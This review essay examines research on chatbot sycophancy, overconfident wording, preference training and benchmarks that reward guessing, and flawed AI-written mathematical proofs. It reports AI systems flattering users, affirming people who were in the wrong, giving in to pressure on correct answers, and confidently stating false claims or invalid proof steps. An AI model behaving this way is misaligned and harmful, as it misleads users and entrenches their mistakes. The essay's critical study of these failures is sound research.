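Participants who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot, which had no special instructions. Their confidence fell sharply, presumably because most of them learned that their guess was wrong without finding the right one. Participants who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong.

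The evidence is strongest for the contrast with random numbers. The difference in how often people found the rule after seeing sequences that fitted their guess, compared with sequences that contradicted it, could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot may also have offered 8-10-12 because it is an obvious sequence after 2-4-6, rather than to please the user. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule, so praise did no more harm than the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples.

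### Opinions: who seems biased

Political questions may have no correct answer for a chatbot to hide, but it can still mention some facts and leave out others. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first experiment, as *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) explains, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some used a version instructed to validate their views, some used a version instructed to question them, and others used the ordinary model. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

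Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both kinds had instructions to push in one direction, so participants were right about the disagreeable chatbots but missed the bias in the agreeable ones. Readers who are confident of a view may regard an answer that supports it as accurate, and so not suspect bias.

After talking to agreeable chatbots, people held more extreme views and were surer of them, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's attitudes, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. This fits Batista and Griffiths' model, in which selective evidence misleads people without any flattery. It also suggests that a chatbot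 that doesn't flatter its users could still entrench their opinions.

Sycophantic advice doesn't always push people further towards their starting view. In an experiment described in an abstract quoted by Human Progress, 1,500 people received AI advice across 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The model used flattering language and gave more reasons for the participant's initial leaning than against it. The advice still moved people away from that leaning on average, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. This may be because participants already knew the arguments for their own side, so even a few opposing ones were new to them. Rathje and colleagues instructed their chatbots to take sides, which probably left less room for opposing arguments.

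### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026) compared people's ratings of a chatbot with its resistance to pressure in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline had no special instructions. They first tested the versions on factual questions, including a set where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

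| Version | Right on general-knowledge questions | Right after repeated challenges | Discussions after which people changed their opinion rating | Discussions after which people were less confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

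The four versions did about equally well on questions without pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave in to pressure but had little effect on its general knowledge. People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. They did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline, possibly because the baseline was already agreeable. On one set of opinion questions, the baseline agreed with the user 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

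Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The people who rated the chatbots were discussing policy, and never saw the accuracy-first version keep a correct answer under pressure while another version abandoned it. The instructions may also have changed the chatbot's tone, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The results therefore don't show that people prefer wrong answers, but a developer who relied on these ratings alone would have rejected the version most resistant to pressure.

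In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one of them a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The emails may have been too short for honest criticism to make a difference.

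### Personal conduct: being told you were right

People also ask chatbots whether they behaved well. They have a stake in the answer and can't look it up. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's community, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

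The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be an average of percentage-point gaps. If so, the models endorsed people more than twice as often as human advisers did on the general questions. However, the rate for those questions counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which excludes more than two thirds of a typical model's replies. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also out of date.

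Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming reply compared with a critical one, on scales of about seven points.

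| Rating | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
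| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People trusted the affirming adviser more, and their view of their own behaviour changed even more than their trust did. If they also favour affirming replies when rating answers for developers, training on those ratings can make models more sycophantic.

The experiments had no neutral reply, so they can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation raising trust and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues left one out partly because readers often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. In the third experiment, the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Some participants had presumably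 behaved well in their real conflicts, so they had good reason to distrust a chatbot that condemned them. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an ongoing experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy, which could help separate the effects of affirmation and criticism.

Participants didn't seem to notice that the affirming chatbot was one-sided. They rated affirming and non-affirming chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. This may be partly because the models seldom told users outright that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Even a reader watching for flattery could easily miss approval expressed in such neutral,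 clinical language.

### Warnings, labels and attitudes to AI

Readers also have beliefs about AI itself, and developers try to influence those beliefs with warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes. In October 2023, researchers showed 508 German adults a chatbot's accurate answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers.

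Participants' attitude to chatbots accounted for about 23% of the variation in trust that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Their attitude to nanoparticles in sunscreen accounted for about 7%, and the disclaimer for about 0.5%. People who already approved of such sunscreen trusted the chatbot more, as one would expect if they took its agreement as a sign of quality. But the researchers asked about these attitudes after participants had read the chat, so a good answer may also have improved their opinion of chatbots. About 55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had been told about the data sources, though excluding them didn't substantially change the results.

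*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments in which the type of disclaimer on AI-written scientific texts did not affect how people perceived the texts.

A label that names AI as the author can fail because readers miss it. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, had 774 people in Germany read a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT wrote all the texts, but only half of the participants were shown a note saying so. The note made no significant difference to ratings of trust, interest or understanding, or to people's willingness to act on the text or share it. Only 41.5% of those shown the note noticed that the text gave a source.

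If the note saying the text was AI-generated had lowered trust by half a point among people who noticed it, the average would have fallen by only about 0.2 points. The study is therefore weak evidence that readers don't care who wrote a text. Hedrih also found, in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, that people who noticed the note were somewhat less willing to share the text than those who missed it. Those who noticed it also tended to have more education and to know more about nutrition, which could explain their caution. When participants summarised the text in a message to a friend, only 17 of 569 mentioned AI. A nutritional scientist had checked the texts, so it was not a mistake to trust them.

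Authorship labels had a large effect on how readers judged flawed arguments. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, gave 505 people a short introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Everyone rated comments from the same pool, but the researchers told each group something different about who had written them.

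| Label | Logic of fallacious comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

All groups gave the sound comments similar ratings, averaging 3.84. People who thought a human was the main author rated sound comments only about half a point above fallacious ones, while the gap in the other groups was about 1.3 points or more. A general preference for human writing doesn't explain this difference, because it would have raised the ratings of sound comments too. With the human label, people either had more trouble seeing errors or were less inclined to mark them down. Both groups who thought a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner on average.

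Readers who saw the AI label were no more critical than readers who saw no label, so the result doesn't show that labelling text as AI-written protects readers. These participants also had two advantages over someone scrolling through comments under a news story. They knew they were looking for fallacies, and half of the comments had one.

### Distrusting AI and following it anyway

People often say they trust AI less than a human adviser. In a second sunscreen experiment, 1,059 people read the same information from either a chatbot or a scientist. They rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. Both ratings are well above the midpoint, so someone who trusts a chatbot less than a scientist may still trust it enough to buy the sunscreen.

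Cheng and colleagues' second experiment tested whether distrust protects people from sycophantic advice. They told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from another person, and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants who thought it came from an AI rated its quality 0.64 points lower and their trust in the adviser's integrity 1.09 points lower. Yet the label did not significantly change how far an affirming reply convinced participants that they were in the right. The researchers could have missed a modest difference, but they found no evidence that distrust cancelled the effect of the advice.

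These results are compatible because judging an adviser and judging one's own conduct are different tasks. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that they asked their flatmate twice to wash up before losing their temper. The user can confirm this from memory, and it counts in their favour whoever points it out, so they can find the reason convincing without trusting the chatbot. In the experiment on fallacies, participants graded a stranger's argument, and who wrote it may have seemed more relevant.

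General distrust also doesn't help a reader notice what a particular answer has left out. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A sceptical reader could check every reason in such a reply, find them all true, and still never consider how the other person saw the argument.

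## How training produces confident, polished answers

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. After this stage, it can continue a page in any style, including a hesitant or clumsy one. Developers usually then train it on examples of good replies, and finally adjust it towards the replies people prefer. This last stage, preference training, can turn a slight preference among raters into a consistent pattern in the model's replies.

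### From raters' choices to a reward

A rater sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Its training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Here x is the question, y₁ is the answer the rater chose, y₂ is the one the rater rejected, and r is the score. The formula applies the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena uses to rank chatbots, to single answers. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the score only as far as it affected the raters' choices.

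Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known ideal solution to this problem (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

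The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard training pushes for reward.

Suppose a model words half its answers cautiously and half assertively. Its cautious answers are right 80% of the time and its assertive ones 76%, perhaps because setting out doubts helps it catch mistakes. The reward model can't check individual answers, but it has learned to score each style at 0.05 points per percentage point of accuracy, plus 0.5 for assertive wording. Cautious answers then score 4.0 and assertive ones 4.3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this 0.3 lead means raters choose the assertive answer 57% of the time.

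| Training pressure (β) | Assertive answers | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 57% | 77.7% |
| 5 | 82% | 76.7% |
| 10 | 95% | 76.2% |

Under strong training pressure, a 57% preference among raters for confident answers produces a model that answers confidently 95% of the time and is slightly less accurate. If the bonus for confidence had been below 0.2, the same training would have made the model more cautious and more accurate.

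Some developers leave the language model as it is, have it write several answers, and show the user the one with the highest score. With four answers in this example, the user would see an assertive one 94% of the time, because the highest-scoring answer is assertive if any of the four is.

Shapira and colleagues work out the equivalent condition for sycophancy. Gentle training makes a model agree more with users' mistakes if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under stronger pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can have the same effect, even when correcting answers score higher on average. A model that almost never agreed with the mistake before training hardly changes. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such reward gaps were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour would drift. They propose subtracting just enough reward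 from agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising. Their formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### Preferences that reward models learn

A reward model can also learn a preference that raters don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, lists, jargon or vagueness. For each feature, they compared four reward models' choices on 100 pairs with the majority choice of three people on each pair.

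Reward models and people both strongly favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is no better than chance. Across all five features tested, people were slightly less likely to choose answers with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were clearly more likely to choose them (+0.36).

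The training data offers a partial explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators picked it 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, they picked it 65.5% of the time. Ordinary answers with technical terms may contain more information. If so, annotators were choosing the information, and the reward model learned to reward the vocabulary as well. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the padded or vague version was labeled worse, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

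Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the same process for expressions of doubt in models from 2023. They put 284 exam questions to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the prompt didn't ask for it, only 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When the prompt encouraged it, most of the models used emphatic phrases more often than hedges. Of the emphatic answers, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged ones, so the wording did give some indication of accuracy.

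Before preference training, versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 hedged more often than they asserted, but afterward they asserted more often than they hedged. A public reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these scores predict that raters would choose a plain answer over a hedged one more than 99% of the time.

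The raters themselves penalized hedges much less than the reward model did. In the comparisons used to train that model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have preferred plain statements, which readers take as confident anyway. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the reward model's scores, which were for short replies about capital cities. Zhou and colleagues call the raters' preference a bias against uncertainty, but raters may have rejected hedged answers because their content was worse, which would produce the same pattern in the data.

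Researchers have also found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers harder for raters to spot.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also judge models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks count only right answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a student taking an exam: if wrong answers carry no penalty, the student should never leave a blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

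"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces factual errors back to pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it has barely seen from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but that would lower its benchmark scores.

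Suppose a model is 30% sure of its best guess on each of 100 questions. If it guesses every time, it gains about 30 points and makes about 70 false statements. If it declines every time, it gets nothing. With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, the average score for a guess with probability p of being right is:

p − L × (1 − p)

If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when p, the chance of being right, is above L / (1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. At a one-point penalty, a model that is 30% sure of each answer would lose 40 points on average by guessing on 100 questions.

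OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The table shows what each would score per 100 questions under three penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | A model that always declines |
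|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

Ordinary scoring ranks o4-mini first, but 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 54% for the newer model.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also removed some correct answers, so all four models lost accuracy. GPT-5 dropped from 49% to 42%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, however, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, so whether the safeguard looks like an improvement depends on the scoring rule.

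Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when it isn't. When they stated the rule, a version of the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. But stating the rule wasn't enough by itself, because with penalties of three and nine points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

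The argument shows what optimizing for benchmark scores would produce, but not how much of the guessing in current products comes from it. It also explains guessing better than tone. A grader that checks only for the right date can give "I think it was 1912" the same mark as "It was 1912", so benchmark scoring puts little pressure on a model to drop the "I think". More of that pressure comes from raters who prefer plain statements.

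### Training for warmth

Changing a model's tone can affect its accuracy, even when developers intend to change nothing else. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had replies from real chatbot conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to imitate the rewritten replies, without using raters or a reward model.

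The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four sets of test questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 4.9 on general trivia and 7.4 on average, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When the user also stated a wrong belief, as in "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, the gap between the warm and original models was 11 points. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

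Further tests ruled out some other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Three models trained in the same way on cold, direct rewrites did about as well as the original models or better, so retraining itself wasn't the cause. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

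Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction go together in human writing, and that models learn the two together. The rewriting may also have softened some corrections, despite the instruction to keep the content. Either way, a style that readers find trustworthy came with less accurate answers. All five models are now old, and the result doesn't show that every warm chatbot is less accurate.

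### Where the headings come from

Chatbots produce headings, bold text and lists in markdown, which marks up plain text with symbols such as # and *. Freeburg (2026) argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that models learn this formatting in pretraining, because much of the well-organised text online comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. Raters who like tidy answers then reinforce it.

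The evidence for the first step is better than for the second. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been through pretraining, produced 28 markdown features in ten essays, so the habit existed before any rater saw an answer. The finished version produced only five, which means later training weakened the habit in the one model family where Freeburg could compare the two stages. Other developers may have strengthened it, and training on the preference for lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data would encourage that, but nobody outside those companies can check without the base models.

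Formatting is at least easy to switch off. Freeburg asked twelve models for essays in plain paragraphs, and eleven used no markdown. GPT-5.4 used none even without the instruction.

### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

Training could also make models state their confidence more often, but this helps readers only if the stated confidence matches the accuracy of the answers. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Kumaran later showed each model its answer again and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and responding "I don't know".

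In four models that don't write out their reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probabilities the same models gave to their chosen options did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. One model, Gemma 4, stated 100 out of 100 confidence on more than 98% of the questions in one set, so a reader could not use its stated confidence to judge which of those answers were right.

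Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The AUC was typically 0.13 higher for standing by the answer when models chose a verbal label, and 0.20 higher when they gave a number. The option probabilities predicted both about equally well. The gap might arise simply because models withdraw an answer whenever their stated confidence is low, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A similar gap between commitment and correctness appeared in four reasoning models.

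So "I'm 95% sure" may reflect how readily the model commits to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. The two are related, though, since the four models without written reasoning withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones on every set of questions.

The same hedge can also mean different things in different subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently by their own standards. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having it answer the question again several times and counting how many of the new answers didn't contradict the sentence. They then defined a hedge's meaning as the average internal confidence of the sentences containing it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with internal confidence of 90%, 70% and 50%,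 it stands for 70%.

For GPT-5, these averages were off by 11 points on new questions from the same set and by 26 points on questions from other sets. Most of the 13 models ranked their phrases in a fairly similar order across sets, but much of that similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one large Qwen model and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore take a hedge from these models as a sign of some doubt, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" indicates little about how much. A model can also be internally confident and wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake every time.

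Prompting can make a model's expressed confidence a better guide to its accuracy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used people's ratings of how confident various phrases sound to turn hedges into numbers. When they told GPT-5-mini to hedge if it was unsure, its AUC on SimpleQA rose from 0.76 to 0.81 and its calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.34. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the same instruction raised the AUC from 0.47 to 0.56, still not far above guessing, and lowered the calibration error only from 0.66 to 0.63. These AUCs count a refusal as zero confidence, so a model can also raise its score by saying "I don't know".

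Tao and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on hedged answers, which improved both measures on several sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues had proposed intervening earlier by adding more hedged answers to the comparison data and warning raters about their bias against hedging. That might stop preference training from removing hedges, but it wouldn't make them accurate, and if raters learned to reward every hedge, the model would learn to hedge all its answers.

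### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI, the document stated in 2025 that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's guidance only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer is slightly worse than none, a model that is 20% sure should guess. If the harm of a wrong answer is nine times the benefit of a right one, a model that is 85% sure should decline. Both policies are consistent with the ranking. The right threshold depends on what the user will do with the answer, which may be obvious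 when the question is about a drug dose but usually isn't when it is about a date.

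## Mathematics and programming

A wrong date in a biography spoils one sentence, but a wrong step in a proof spoils every later step that depends on it. Here is a short proof in the style of a textbook, or of a good chatbot:

> **Claim.** If n² is a multiple of 12, then n is a multiple of 12.
>
> **Proof.** Since 12 = 3 × 4, the number n² is a multiple of both 3 and 4. Because 3 divides the product n × n, it must divide n. Likewise, because 4 divides the product n × n, it must divide n. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, n is a multiple of 3 × 4 = 12.

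The claim is false, because 6² = 36 is a multiple of 12 but 6 is not. The only mistake in the reasoning is in the sentence that begins "Likewise". A prime number that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied, so the step works for 3. But 4 is not prime, and it can divide n × n even when n has only one factor of 2.

The mistake doesn't show in the wording. Changing each 4 to a 5 and each 12 to a 15 makes the proof correct without changing any words, so a reader who judged the two versions by tone, length or layout would have to rate them equally. Trying out examples helps only if the reader picks the right ones, since 12 and 24 fit the claim while 6 and 18 refute it.

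Research papers contain far more steps, so a paper can be wrong even when nearly every sentence in it is right. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that every step of a 1,000-step argument is right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. To raise that chance to 99%, the model would have to get each step right about 99.999% of the time. A real proof is more likely to hold up than this calculation suggests, because mathematicians can often repair a bad step and a model may catch some of its own mistakes.

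### The smell of a proof

Mathematicians don't check every line of the work they build on. They tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). They also form an impression of a proof before they check it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call this impression the proof's "smell", by analogy with the "code smell" that makes programmers suspicious of a program.

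A proof's "smell", the impression it gives an experienced reader, is a guide to its correctness because the same person does the reasoning and the writing. Mathematicians with good intuition tend to write convincing proofs that are largely correct, with fixable errors. Those without it tend to leave enough superficial problems to make an experienced reader suspicious. A proof also smells better if it seems to explain something, by showing which steps are crucial and which are routine. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but a mathematician can more easily repair a proof if its strategy is clear, sound and similar to earlier successful arguments. Klowden and Tao add that papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, so referees rely on smell more than they should.

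How a proof reads is weaker evidence of whether it is correct when an AI wrote it. A model trained to produce text that looks like a correct proof can write one that seems flawless but asserts, in Klowden and Tao's example, that all odd numbers are prime. A model trained only to pass formal checks may instead produce what they call an "odorless" proof, which is correct but gives the reader little insight.

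Kontorovich imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, and says he would not rely on it. Readers can judge a human author's paper by the quality of the exposition, the handling of special cases and whether the techniques are standard. He argues that these signals no longer separate the good papers from the bad one when all 100 come from one system. He quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who feels less motivated to read a paper whose author was aiming for plausibility instead of stating what they believed.

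Kontorovich also says that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable. This is too strong, because mathematicians use published papers, which he accepts contain errors. His objection is stronger when results depend on one another. If a theorem relied on 70 of the AI's papers, each with a 99% chance of being correct, there would be only about an even chance (0.99^70) that all of them were correct.

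An unfamiliar style may also mislead readers who learned to judge proofs by reading human ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid had already established at each point. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other foundations, compared with 13% in Heath's standard English translation. The models' proofs were also longer, averaging between 375 and 702 words, against 314 in Heath. Mathematicians may find it tiring to read a proof that rebuilds so much from the foundations, even if it is correct. However, the researchers did not ask mathematicians what they thought of the proofs. Their human baseline is also a single ancient text, so modern authors might differ from Euclid too.

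### What expert graders find

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI proofs fail under expert scrutiny. Its July 2026 version has 77 problems written by research mathematicians in their own fields, including 23 open questions. Models can search the web and use mathematical software. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the answers without knowing which model produced them.

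GPT-5.4 gave a complete solution to 49% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 32%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often current models make them. The table shows the four kinds of mistakes that graders marked and how often two graders agreed about the same answer in a separate check.

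| Error | What it covers | How common it was | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Invalid steps, unfounded assumptions | The most common error; 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers | 66.7% |
| Calculation | Mistakes in arithmetic or algebra | Well below 20% | 70.4% |
| Concept | Fundamental misunderstandings | 10% of all answers | 74.0% |
| Hallucination | Theorems or papers that don't exist | Well below 20% | 74.4% |

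Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was right, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was wrong. The second figure is a weak result, because two graders who each marked 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time. Some of the disagreement arose because the second grader didn't know a theorem the model cited was real, and marked a correct solution as wrong. Even a professional mathematician can have trouble judging a proof outside their speciality.

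The mistakes were also hard to spot. Schmitt and colleagues report that models usually added a single wrong claim or simplifying assumption that made the problem much easier and stated it confidently, for example as a consequence of a "well-known result". They found no evidence that the models knew these claims were wrong.

One problem asked for a formula that counts a certain type of graph. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, correctly worked out the first three counts, which are 2, 9 and 21, then stated that they implied a quadratic formula. They don't, because a quadratic can be fitted to any three such values. The quadratic through these three gives 38 for the next count instead of 34. For case 10,000, which the benchmark also asks about, it gives about 250 million instead of 111 billion. A reader who checked the model's arithmetic on only the first three cases would have found no errors.

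Models almost never responded that they couldn't solve a problem, even on the open problems, although users strongly preferred that response to a convincing false proof. Asking a second model doesn't always help, because different models sometimes took the same wrong shortcut. Running the same model again can expose other errors. In three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on Euclid, experts confirmed between seven and ten faulty proofs per run, but no proposition failed in all three.

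A proof can reach the correct final answer and still be invalid. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) describes the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 AI proofs from mid-2025, of which human graders judged 43% correct. When graders required a valid proof as well as the right answer, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 fell by nearly 30%, while that of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 8%. The best model graded proofs with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for people, but three of the four models that Henkel compares performed worst when grading their own proofs. These models are long out of date, but the comparison gives a reason to check a proof with a different model from the one that wrote it.

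### The 722 manuscripts

AI now solves major open problems, so a reader who dismisses all AI mathematics as polished nonsense will reject some correct proofs. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude.

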